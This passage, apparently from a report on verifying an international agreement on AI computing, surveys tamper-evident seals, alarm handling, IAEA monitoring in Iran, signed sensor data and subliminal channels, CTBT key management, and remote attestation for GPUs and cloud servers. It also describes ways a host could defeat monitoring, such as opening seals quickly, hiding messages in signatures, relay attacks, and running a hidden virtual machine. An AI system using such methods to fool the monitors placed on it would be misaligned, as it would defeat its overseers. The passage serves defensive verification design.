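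Erasure works best when the device holds a secret that the owner can replace. A bank can send a new terminal with new keys the next day, and it doesn't much matter who opened the old one. An inspector often cares most about the record of what happened, which nobody can recreate. Tamper evidence suits this case better, because if a device erased its record whenever someone disturbed it, a host could get rid of an unfavorable reading by hitting the box and calling it an accident.

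A treaty device that detects tampering should probably erase its private key, so that nobody can forge new reports, but keep the reports it has already signed, which the monitor can still check. It should also be separate from the AI chip's basic functions. Otherwise, a false alarm would disable expensive hardware, and the host would have a good reason to refuse the device.

Neither set of rules is designed to protect against a hostile state. A certificate shows only that a laboratory with limited time and money tested one design against agreed requirements.

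### How well seals stand up to attack

Roger Johnston and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years trying to open and reclose seals without an inspector noticing. Their published summary covers 244 designs, from cheap commercial seals to electronic ones. One practised person could defeat the seals in an average of 1.4 minutes each, and half of them in 43 seconds or less. Expensive, high-tech seals were not reliably better than simple ones.

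These figures exclude the time spent devising and practising each attack. Many of the seals were ordinary commercial products, and a treaty inspector might examine them more carefully than a customer would. Still, the results are bad enough that a monitor shouldn't treat an intact seal as proof that nobody opened the container.

Johnston's group found that better inspection often helped more than a better seal. Inspectors did better when they knew the likely attacks, had handled defeated seals, and could compare a suspect seal with an unused one. Minor changes to a seal or how people used it also stopped many attacks. Johnston also proposed a seal that uses the banks' method. It stores a secret when the inspector closes it and erases the secret when anyone opens it. An intruder can try to hide a scratch on a seal but cannot restore an erased secret without knowing it.

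There is less public evidence about enclosures. Smartt and Gastelum compare their cost, power supply and ease of inspection, but don't give figures for how long they resist attack. Haddal, Blair and Finch report in *International Nuclear Safeguards and Sandia National Laboratories (SNL)* that Sandia independently tests equipment to help the IAEA decide whether to certify it for routine use. In the late 1990s, Sandia assessed an electronic seal that the IAEA later used widely. Such independent testing seems essential for a treaty device, although rival parties would each want their own testers.

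### A hundred alarms a year

Most alarms will have innocent causes, such as a dying battery or a cleaner who bumps into a cabinet. Suppose a monitor has 10,000 devices, each with a 1 per cent chance of an innocent alarm in any year. It should then expect

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 alarms a year,

or about two a week. If the host tampers with one device and sets off its alarm, the expected total rises to 101. Chance alone typically moves the total by about ten in either direction, so counting alarms will not reveal the tampering. The monitor has to investigate individual cases, and if it can afford to follow up only 20 alarms, chosen at random, it has about an 80 per cent chance of missing the real one.

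A hundred visits a year is feasible, since the IAEA's roughly 245 inspectors went on about 2,000 missions a year as of 2014. But if each of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips had its own device with the same alarm rate, there would be about 550 alarms a day. The parties would then need far more reliable devices, or would have to protect whole racks or rooms instead of individual chips.

Pairing devices helps. Suppose the monitor arranges the 10,000 devices as 5,000 pairs, each pair watching the same thing in different ways, such as a seal and a camera. If innocent alarms are independent and equally likely in every week, both devices in a pair will raise one in the same week about

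5,000 × 52 × (0.01 / 52)² ≈ 0.01 times a year,

or once a century across the whole system. A double alarm would therefore deserve immediate attention. In practice a power cut or a software fault could affect both devices, so they should share as little as possible. The monitor would also have to follow up single alarms, because a skilled intruder might set off only one.

Host and monitor need to agree on the follow-up before the first alarm. Otherwise every request for a visit will look like an accusation, and the host can delay while it removes the evidence. A procedure might have these steps:

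1. The host reports the alarm within hours and leaves the device alone.
2. The monitor compares it with camera pictures, neighbouring devices and power records.
3. If these don't explain the alarm, an inspector arrives within a fixed number of days, takes the device away for examination and installs a spare.
4. The inspector checks again whatever the device was protecting.
5. If the cause remains unknown, the parties record the case as unresolved, with consequences that grow if such cases accumulate at one site.

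Step 4 is much easier for nuclear material than for computing. An inspector who finds a broken seal can weigh the uranium again. Counting the AI chips again would show whether any are missing, but not what they computed in the meantime. The 10,000-chip data centre described earlier, using all its chips together, would reach the draft treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. An agreement that allowed several days to respond to an alarm affecting the whole site would need some other record of what the chips did.

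### Iran's cameras

These protections don't work if the host refuses access. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted more monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement required, including cameras in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021, after the United States had left the deal, Iran stopped applying these extra measures. Under a temporary arrangement with the IAEA, the equipment kept running and inspectors serviced it every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under IAEA seal. If Iran returned to the deal, the agency could examine the recordings and fill the gap in its records.

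This was a sensible compromise because it let Iran withhold information without destroying it, but it depended on the recordings surviving. In June 2021, an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment, and data was lost. That September, UN News' *IAEA strikes deal with Iran on monitoring of nuclear programme* (2021) quoted IAEA head Rafael Grossi as warning that the agency's confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had recently declined significantly.

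The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) records that the agency agreed to let Iranian security and judicial officials analyse a sample camera, with inspectors present, before it could replace the cameras at the Karaj workshop. The host was certifying the equipment years after the agency had begun using cameras in the country. The IAEA installed the new cameras that December, but it could not be sure that the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime.

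In June 2022 Iran told the IAEA to remove the equipment it had installed under the deal. The June edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) lists 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy-water plant. About forty other cameras stayed in operation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). The agency thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it reinstalled the equipment within three to four weeks, but Iran did not allow this.

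By November 2022, the gap in camera monitoring had lasted five months. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2022) described how the agency could try to address it. The agency would first have to confirm that the stored recordings were genuine and complete, then compare them with Iran's declarations and production records, and carry out further inspections. It would still have considerable difficulty confirming how many centrifuges Iran had during the months without cameras. It could eventually establish a new baseline for later monitoring, but this would take a long time and remain uncertain.

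Monitoring in Iran got much worse in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November. But on 20 November Iran ended the agreement on inspection procedures, and further American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 again halted the agency's work. In June, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that Iran was allowing access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

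That was still the situation in November 2026. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency did not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant was. Iran argued that talks on inspections could not resume while the United States was threatening more attacks. It also worried about the confidentiality of what inspectors learned, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The IAEA suggested "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back.

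If inspectors regain access, they can measure whatever enriched uranium they find and compare it with the agency's last estimate, which included 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent. They have no comparable recent figure for Iran's centrifuges, because since February 2021 the agency has had no access to the workshops that make and assemble them.

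## Signing monitoring data and managing the keys

A host country could alter a monitoring device's data without opening the device, because the data may leave the country through cables and computers that the host controls. A digital signature on each report lets the monitor detect any change made along the way, but someone has to create the signing key and vouch for it. Much of the early thinking about who should do this comes from Sandia, where engineers designed seismic sensors to detect nuclear tests from inside the Soviet Union.

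### Listening from inside the country

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations outside the testing country could readily monitor that limit, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). A complete ban would be harder to monitor, because a small explosion, or one muffled by an underground cavity, produces only a weak signal. *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (Sandia National Laboratories, 1989) estimates that stations would have to be 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart, and the Soviet Union was so large that this meant placing them inside the country.

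Sandia had long worked on unattended stations. Sandia Lab News' *Sandia Lab to Design, Build Seismic Station for DOD* (1964) describes a Pentagon commission for a prototype that could record for 90 days without staff. Satellite links made a more advanced model possible in 1978. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's FACT Site* records that the laboratory set up a network in 1981 and 1982 to test how well the equipment worked over long periods. In one design, the seismometers sat in a steel tube in a borehole filled with concrete. Anyone digging toward them would shake them, so they could also detect attempts at tampering.

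The link to the monitor was easier to attack. A host could test a bomb and send the monitor a recording from a quiet day instead of the live data.

### Who can read the data and who can forge it

Gustavus Simmons, who headed Sandia's mathematics department, worked on this problem for years. Encryption helps prevent the host from altering the data without being detected. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which the sender adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit message and encrypts all 64 bits. Suppose only the station and the monitor have the key. The monitor decrypts what arrives and checks that it ends in 16 zeros. If the host has changed the encrypted message, the decrypted version will be essentially random, with a 1 in 65,536 chance of ending in 16 zeros. Including the time in the message guards against replays.

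The host will object that it can't read what is leaving its territory. The station might be sending details of the bomb's design along with the seismic data. If the host gets the key in advance, it can read the messages but can also forge them. The monitor could hand over each key after the message is sent, but the host would then find any leak too late to stop it.

Alternatively, the station can send readable data and add an authenticator, a short number that it calculates from the data and a key it shares with the monitor. The host can read every measurement but can't change one without the monitor detecting it. But the monitor has the same key, so it could invent a record of an explosion and calculate a valid authenticator for it. This doesn't matter while the monitor uses the data only for itself, but if it shows a record to other countries as evidence of a violation, the host can say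 that the monitor made it up, and the other countries can't tell which of them is lying.

A signature with a private and a public key improves on this. The host can have the public key from the start and check each message before passing it on, without being able to sign anything. But if the monitor installed the private key, it may have kept a copy and could forge records as before. The host could also disown a genuine record by claiming that a defecting official had taken the key. One remedy is for the station to generate its own key after both sides have sealed the station, so that no person ever sees the key, but both sides then have to trust the component that generates it.

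Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, avoids the need for a component that everyone trusts by joining several authentication channels. In a simple version, the host, the monitor and perhaps a third country each put their own signing unit in the station. A record *D* then carries three signatures,

Sign(*k*ₕ, *D*), Sign(*k*ₘ, *D*), Sign(*k*ₜ, *D*),

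and counts as genuine only if all three are valid. A forger would need all three private keys. Each party therefore has to trust only the unit it supplied, and everyone can read the data.

| Method | Can the host read the data before it leaves? | Who could forge a record? |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption with a key shared by station and monitor | No | The monitor |
| Readable data with a shared-key authenticator | Yes | The monitor |
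| Readable data, signed with a key the monitor installed | Yes | The monitor, if it kept a copy |
| Readable data, signed by each party's own unit | Yes | Only all the parties together |

The third signer is worth having even if the host and monitor are the only parties to the treaty. With two signers, a host caught cheating could publish its own private key and then claim that the monitor, which now had both keys, had forged the record. That claim would be harder to make if a neutral country had also signed the record. The treaty would also need a rule for missing signatures, or the host could block the evidence by letting its own unit break down.

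Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the sensors worked and that anyone who wanted to cheat would do so by manipulating the data. The parties can also disagree about how to interpret genuine data. In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit, and the dispute was over how to convert seismic signals into yields. The rock under the Nevada test site absorbs an unusually large share of the seismic energy. When American scientists applied a formula based on Nevada to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, they got 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that, with the best correction for this effect, the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. They also think that American opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one, which better signatures would not have prevented.

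### Messages hidden in signatures

Simmons also discovered that the part of a message that proves it is genuine can carry a second message that the host can't see. He called this a subliminal channel. For example, if a report can be signed in two valid ways, the station can use one signature to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. The host finds either signature valid and lets the report through.

Some signature schemes offer an enormous number of valid signatures for each report. One of those that Simmons examined is by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal. It uses a public prime number *p* and a public number *w*. The station has a private key *u* and a public key *k* = *w*ᵘ mod *p*, where "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*. To sign a report *m*, the station does the following:

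1. It picks a random number *r* and calculates *x* = *w*ʳ mod *p*.
2. It finds a number *y* for which *m* = *ux* + *ry*, mod (*p* − 1).
3. It sends *m*, *x* and *y*.

Anyone can check the signature by confirming that *w*ᵐ and *k*ˣ*x*ʸ leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. Because nobody can check that *r* was random, a dishonest station can use a secret message as *r*, and anyone who knows the private key *u* can recover the message.

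For example, let *p* = 23, *w* = 5 and *u* = 6, so that *k* = 8. The station wants to sign the report 9 and hide the number 7 in the signature. It sets *r* = 7, which gives *x* = 17 and *y* = 15. The host accepts the signature because 5⁹ and 8¹⁷ × 17¹⁵ both leave a remainder of 11 when divided by 23. The monitor, which secretly kept a copy of *u*, calculates 9 − 6 × 17 = −93. It then recovers the hidden number, 7, by finding the *r* for which 15*r* and −93 leave the same remainder when divided by 22. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so the hidden message can be about as long as the report.

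The monitor can receive a short hidden message even without the private key. The station signs the report repeatedly, with a new random number each time, until the signature contains the message's bits. Hiding ten bits this way takes about 1,024 attempts on average, which is quick for a computer.

In the 1970s American planners considered moving missiles around a field of 1,000 silos, only 100 of which would be occupied, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack all of them. A sealed unit in each silo would report whether it held a missile, and the Soviet Union would supply the cryptographic part. This was meant to let the Soviet Union count the missiles without learning where they were, but a hidden message of only ten bits, enough to number 1,024 silos, could have given away a missile's location. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) recounts that experts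 had already approved the scheme when Simmons noticed the flaw. The US National Security Agency agreed that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the scheme, reportedly because it cost too much. The story relies on an account that Simmons wrote about twenty years later, and ScienceBlogs mentions doubts about some of the details, including which missile the plan was for.

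A host can protect itself by insisting on a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each report, as some versions of RSA do. If each party supplies its own signing unit, every unit must use such a scheme. The host should also examine the data closely, because the last digits of a seismic reading are mostly noise and a rigged instrument could hide a message in them. The parties could agree to round the readings before the station signs them, which is a mild form of the information barrier used for warheads.

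### The test-ban monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first. CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation preparing for the treaty, counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in July 2026. Nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing: those of China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023, according to European Interest's *Nuclear weapons monitor warns over risk of escalation*. Until the treaty enters into force, no state can use it to request an on-site inspection.

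The organisation's International Monitoring System operates anyway, and it has detected all of North Korea's declared tests. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives these numbers for the end of 2025:

| Type of station | What it detects | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 120 | 110 |
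| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |
| Total | | 321 | 293 |

Another eight stations were in place but not yet certified, and 14 of the 16 planned laboratories were certified. The network will eventually cover 89 host states. Only 50 of them have signed an agreement or arrangement with the organisation about its facilities, and 42 of these agreements and arrangements are in force.

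Sandia studied how to secure this network in the 1990s, and its *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key signatures for multilateral treaties like this one. With secret keys, each of the 188 signatories would need a separate key for each of the 321 stations, or 60,348 keys in all. If all the signatories shared one secret key per station, any of them could forge that station's data. Signatures require only 321 public keys, one per station.

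Each state can check the signatures itself, which matters because the CTBTO has no authority to decide whether anyone has broken the treaty. *Putting the CTBT into practice* (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009) contrasts this with the IAEA, which assesses the evidence and reports its findings to governments. The CTBTO's data centre in Vienna processes the measurements and publishes lists of events, but states can also get the raw data and analyse it in their own national centres. A government that distrusts the staff in Vienna can therefore confirm that they passed on exactly what the station signed.

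*Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), also from Sandia, recommended signing the commands that stations receive as well as the data, since a false command could be as useful to a cheat as false data. It also recommended tamper protection for the sensors, temporary data storage at the station, and having at least two people work on each event bulletin. It warned that the data centre could become a single point of failure and that the parties still had to agree on which threats they were defending against. Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* proposed a key management scheme that would distribute trust among several parties.

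Managing the keys is now routine work for station operators. CTBTO scheduled a three-day course in Vienna in April 2026 for the operators who do it. According to the course description, they generate a key pair for the station, submit the public key with a certificate request, and then retrieve and install the certificate. They have to know how to do this in the station's software and on several makes of digitiser, the device that turns a sensor's electrical signal into numbers.

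This arrangement gives the host more power than Simmons's did. Governments nominate the operators, and an operator who copied a private key could sign false data for the host. Signing data in the digitiser also doesn't protect the cable that connects it to the sensor, so the station still needs locks, alarms and visits.

Overlapping coverage makes up for much of this. Coxhead and Jepsen point out that most events of interest would register at several stations, usually in different countries. A host that falsified its own station's data would have to explain why its neighbours had recorded an explosion. This overlap may well protect the network better than the signatures do, but it works only because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground hundreds of kilometres away. Training an AI model has no comparable effect abroad, so an agreement on computing would depend much more on the keys.

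### Several officers for each certificate

Whoever controls a certificate authority can use it to certify a false key, so governments that distrust each other will not want one official to control it. Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe how one international body, which they don't name, dealt with this problem. They say that the body monitors the environment worldwide and that its data could have serious political consequences. In 1999 it began developing a system to sign the data from its stations.

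The body first considered threshold signatures, in which *n* parties each hold a share of a private key and any *m* of them can sign together without revealing their shares to one another. It rejected them, although they look ideal for rival governments. Having many parties sign measurements at a remote station would have been too complicated. The body could still have used them for the certificates alone, but researchers had found that in some schemes a small group could forge a signature, and that a dishonest participant could learn the whole key while the group was creating it.

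Political objections ruled out the remaining options. Many governments restricted the export of encryption at the time, and several participants didn't want the body to spread RSA around the world, because RSA can encrypt messages as well as sign them. They preferred the US Digital Signature Standard (DSS), which was meant only for signing, but no practical threshold version of it existed. DSS is also related to ElGamal's scheme and, like it, uses a random number that can hide a message, so the scheme they preferred could still be used to communicate secretly. This probably mattered little to the body, whose data was open to all its members, but it could matter a lot to a host with a sealed device near its secrets.

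The body decided to divide the authority among people instead:

1. A team at the station generates the pair of keys and satisfies itself that nobody has interfered.
2. The observers send the public key to the key management centre in messages that they sign themselves.
3. Officers at the centre check the observers' signatures and other evidence that they were there.
4. If at least *m* of the *n* officers approve, the certificate authority issues the certificate.
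5. The data centre uses the certificate to check everything the station sends.

This is easier to build than a threshold scheme, but the certificate authority still has a complete private key, so someone who took control of its computer might be able to issue certificates without asking the officers. A good threshold scheme would not have this weakness.

Choosing *m* and *n* is a political decision as much as a technical one. A group of *m* dishonest officers can certify a false key, and *n* − *m* + 1 can block a genuine one. If there are five officers, two from each of two rival blocs and one from a neutral country, and three must approve, neither bloc can certify or block a key on its own. This is impossible without the neutral officer, because when the two sides have equal numbers, any threshold low enough to stop one side from blocking a key also lets that side certify a false one. An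 agreement between only the United States and China would have to accept one of these risks, and blocking is the safer one because everyone can see it happen.

Dividing the work among contractors required extra coordination. At least six contractors around the world helped write the detailed specifications, and different contractors were sometimes responsible for the signing systems of different sensor types. The usual standard for signing separate messages had no agreed label for DSS, so the contractors had to agree on one themselves. For continuous data, the body defined its own format, which reserved 40 bytes in each block for the signature. That exactly fits a DSS signature of the time, which consists of two 20-byte numbers. A common type of RSA signature takes up 256 bytes, and replacing an ageing algorithm with one that produces signatures this large would mean changing the format at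 every station and data centre.

A standard certificate request normally includes a signature made with the new private key, which proves that the device has that key. Some detectors deep underground or on the seabed could not produce such a request, so people at the site read out the public key and vouched for it. The body tested this procedure successfully in the laboratory.

Keys also expire. The body set a lifetime of at least five years and worked out a preliminary procedure in which the old key signs the request for the new one. A station that can't store both keys has to start using the new one immediately, and nobody can authenticate its data until the certificate arrives. There was also a risk that an official who had lost the right to send commands could still control a station that hadn't received notice of the change. Requiring two people to send the same command would have reduced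 this risk, but the body had not yet introduced that requirement.

When Crawford and Chadwick wrote their account, between a quarter and a third of the stations were sending signed data, and the signatures worked. But many staff found public-key cryptography hard to understand, and even those who understood the system disliked the extra work. Crawford and Chadwick called it a qualified success and attributed much of that success to dedicated staff and the support of governments. They also concluded that the signatures had not created trust by themselves. The signatures depended on the many stations, several kinds of measurement and staff from many countries that the body already had.

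### Passports

Electronic passports work without a shared authority. Each country has its own root key, which it uses to certify the keys that sign the data in its passports' chips. Countries exchange their root certificates through diplomatic channels, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, runs a directory that helps distribute certificates. A border officer in Japan can therefore check a Brazilian passport even though the two countries share no secret. No country has to let another certify its citizens, and if Brazil's root key leaks, Japanese passports are still safe.

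This works because a passport is a statement by a government about its own citizen. The signature proves that Brazil issued the passport, but Brazil could have issued it in a false name. Under an AI agreement, the same method would suit a host's declarations, such as a list of its data centres, because the monitor mainly needs proof of who made them. The method would be a poor way to certify monitoring devices, because a host that controlled the only root could certify a key it kept on an ordinary laptop.

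The host and the monitor could instead each certify every device with their own root, and treat a report as evidence only if the device had both certificates. This applies Simmons's idea to certificates, and it would show other countries that both sides had accepted the device. But it would not help if the manufacturer had kept a copy of the device's private key. To guard against this, the device would have to generate a new key pair after both sides had examined it, while observers from each side recorded the public key.

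## Checking what software a distant computer is running

A valid signature shows which device sent a report, but not which program on the device produced it. A host could leave the casing and the key alone, load a program that always reports compliance, and let the device sign the results. Remote attestation reveals this swap because the device also signs a measurement of its own software.

### How a computer measures its software

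A computer starts in stages. A small program built into the chip loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, and the bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. A stage can't be trusted to hash itself, because an altered copy could report the hash of the original, so each stage hashes the next one before running it. Nothing hashes the first program, so the manufacturer has to store it where nobody can change it, and it forms part of the root of trust.

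The hashes go into a register, a small protected memory that returns to a fixed value, such as zero, when the machine restarts. Software cannot write a number of its choice into the register. It can only extend it:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next piece of code)

where H is the hash function.

This example uses a toy hash function and three-byte programs to keep the arithmetic short enough to follow. The function starts at 0. For each number in the input, it adds the number to the running value, squares the result and keeps the remainder after division by 997.

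| Stage | Code | Hash of the code | Register afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12, 200, 45 | 848 | 267 |
| Bootloader | 7, 92, 160 | 231 | 903 |
| Kernel | 33, 18, 250 | 443 | 915 |

For the firmware, 12² is 144, (144 + 200)² leaves a remainder of 690 when divided by 997, and (690 + 45)² leaves 848. Hashing the old register value, 0, followed by 848 gives 267.

Suppose the host changes the bootloader's middle byte from 92 to 93. The bootloader's hash becomes 897, and the register goes to 90 instead of 903. The unchanged kernel still has the hash 443, but the register ends at 455. A monitor that expects 915 can tell that something is different.

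The altered bootloader is now in control, and it could try to repair the register by supplying a false hash for the kernel. This works with the toy function. If the bootloader supplies 182 instead of 443, the register comes out at 915 again, and anyone can find 182 by working the function backwards. Nobody knows a practical way to work SHA-256 backwards, and guessing would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

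The monitor can't tell from the final value which stage changed, so the machine usually also sends a log of the individual hashes. The monitor recalculates the register from the log and compares the result with the signed value. In the example, the log would show 848, 897 and 443, which points to the bootloader. If the host edited the log, the recalculated value would no longer match the signed one, so the log needs no separate protection.

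### What the monitor checks

Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* divides the root of trust into the code that starts the measurements, the registers that hold them and the component that signs them. The full exchange is:

1. The monitor sends a nonce.
2. The device signs the register values and the nonce, and sends this signed report (often called a quote) with its log and certificates.
3. The monitor checks the signature and follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's root certificate.
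4. It checks whether the issuer has revoked any of the certificates, for instance because a key leaked.
5. It confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. It compares the measurements with the reference values.

The fourth step is easy to neglect, but a monitor with last month's revocation list would accept a key that the manufacturer revoked last week. The monitor also needs to know which versions of the device's own security firmware have known flaws. Gloria Z argues that the monitor should consider a machine insecure as soon as a patch exists that the machine hasn't installed.

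Commercial systems often make access to something valuable depend on passing these checks. For example, an AI company can encrypt its model and release the key only to a machine that has passed, so an unapproved program cannot decrypt the model. A treaty monitor usually has nothing comparable to withhold, so it can only object when a check fails, unless the parties have agreed on a consequence.

### From a separate chip to a virtual machine

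The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) brought attestation to ordinary computers. The first deployed version dates from 2003, and Windows 11 now requires TPM 2.0. The original design is a separate chip with measurement registers and a unique key installed at the factory. It stores whatever hashes the main processor sends and signs them on request. The measurements start with the firmware, so the monitor has to know and trust all the software from there up to the operating system. The TPM also doesn't isolate programs from one another, so an intruder who takes over the operating system after startup can interfere with all of them while the registers still show a clean start.

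Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single application. The processor measures the application as it loads it into an isolated area called an enclave, and encrypts the enclave's memory. The monitor no longer has to trust the operating system, which runs outside the enclave. But early enclaves had little memory, and developers had to write software specially for them.

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization-Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) protect an entire virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cloud companies run many virtual machines on one physical machine using a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read their memory. TDX and SEV-SNP prevent this. Existing software can run with few changes, but the monitor again has to trust an operating system, in this case the one inside the virtual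 machine. To limit the risk, developers leave out of it anything they don't need, such as remote login and tools for installing more software.

| Design | What it measures | Software the monitor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| TPM | The physical machine's startup software | Firmware, operating system and applications |
| SGX | One application | That application and Intel's supporting software |
| TDX and SEV-SNP | One virtual machine | Everything in the virtual machine, and the processor's firmware |

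The newer designs suit a customer who cares only about the part of a machine they rent, but a treaty monitor also cares what the rest is doing. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second virtual machine next to the approved one and run a different model in it, while the first continues to produce correct reports. The old TPM had an advantage here because it measured the software that controlled the whole machine. An arrangement for AI chips would probably need both to protect the virtual machine and to measure the hypervisor underneath it.

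### Attesting many GPUs at once

Most AI computation runs on GPUs, which have their own memory and firmware. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for them with its Hopper generation. Each GPU has a unique key and produces its own report, so the monitor needs one report from the virtual machine on the main processor and another from each GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that in the next generation, Blackwell, the links between the processor and the GPUs and among the GPUs are encrypted, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the certificates and measurements pass verification.

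NVIDIA says a GPU's measurements cover its hardware configuration, its firmware, its state at startup and while running, and the low-level code that its driver loads. It doesn't list the AI program or the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Unless the virtual machine's software measures those, the monitor knows only that the GPU is genuine and correctly configured.

NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows how to check a server with eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them. The program sends the GPUs a nonce and checks their reports, then does the same for the switches with a new nonce. It also checks that the GPUs and switches are connected as expected, and only then marks the GPUs as ready for work. Users cannot change the policy that decides what passes, so a monitor that wanted to add a condition would need its own software.

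Hopper's method assigns the whole group of GPUs to one customer, while newer Blackwell B300 servers can divide their GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight that share the switches. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer can verify the virtual machine, the GPUs' security mode and readiness, and whether the connections it can see are working. But the attestation does not yet cover the program that manages the switches, that program's settings, or the routing tables that determine where data goes. A monitor might therefore know that eight GPUs are genuine but be unable to prove from the same evidence which other GPUs they can exchange data with. This is a serious gap if an agreement limits how many chips may work together.

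NVIDIA's current Vera Rubin generation combines 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in one rack. NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin chips are in full production, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* says confidential computing now extends to the whole rack. In a June conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) still listed open problems, including how to bind separate components into one trusted system. Without this binding, a host can use a relay attack, in which an altered machine passes the monitor's nonce to a genuine machine elsewhere and returns its answer. The host could also swap a component after the check.

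Even the parts that aren't GPUs need several reports. In a tray of switches, NVIDIA separately attests the management controller's software, a programmable chip, the processor's firmware and the switch's firmware. The tray's TPM also signs measurements of the bootloaders. A data centre with 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs would fill 139 racks and have about 15,000 GPUs and main processors to check, plus the switches.

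Checking that many signatures is easy. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) needed about 5 milliseconds to verify a report from a cloud enclave in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. At that speed, one computer could check 15,000 reports in under 80 seconds. Keeping the reference values for all these components correct and up to date would take much more work.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

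Apple uses attestation to let iPhones check its servers. Since 2024 its Private Cloud Compute has handled AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, and Apple wants users to know that even its own staff cannot read them. In the terms of a treaty, the phone is the monitor and Apple is both host and manufacturer. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a process with these main steps:

1. Apple publishes the measurements of each software release in a log, from which nobody can remove an entry without others noticing.
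2. A server measures the code it runs. It accepts only code that Apple has signed, and it has no remote login that would let staff add more.
3. The phone checks the server's certificate and compares its measurements with the log.
4. If they match a release in the log, the phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it.

If Apple wanted to run a version of its server software that secretly copied users' requests, it would have to list that version in the log, where researchers could find it, because phones refuse to send data to unlisted versions. The log cannot prevent Apple from running bad software, but it makes doing so secretly hard. A relay run by another company also hides each phone's internet address, which makes it difficult to send a chosen user's requests to a compromised server.

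Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders confirm that the log is consistent, download the software and run it in a simulated server on a Mac. Researchers can also modify the software there to see how it behaves. Apple has released the source code of some important parts, including the part that creates and checks attestations. It offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attack.

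Outside researchers cannot rebuild the whole system from source code, because Apple publishes only some of the code, and analysing a finished program is much slower than reading its source. Apple may also publish software up to 90 days after logging it. For a phone user, the prospect of later discovery may be enough deterrent. But a large data centre could break a limit on training in little more than a day, so a treaty monitor would have to examine each release before the host ran it.

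To protect the hardware, Apple takes high-resolution images of the servers' components before sealing each server, then checks the servers again at the data centre with an outside observer present. Apple (2026) published a report by the accountants Ernst & Young, who examined its statement about its controls over preparing the servers for service for the year to April 2026. The examination gives users some assurance that Apple follows its own procedures. But Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's assessment, noted that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, so attestation gives users only limited guarantees. A certificate issued by Apple is little help to a user who thinks Apple might deliberately certify a false server.

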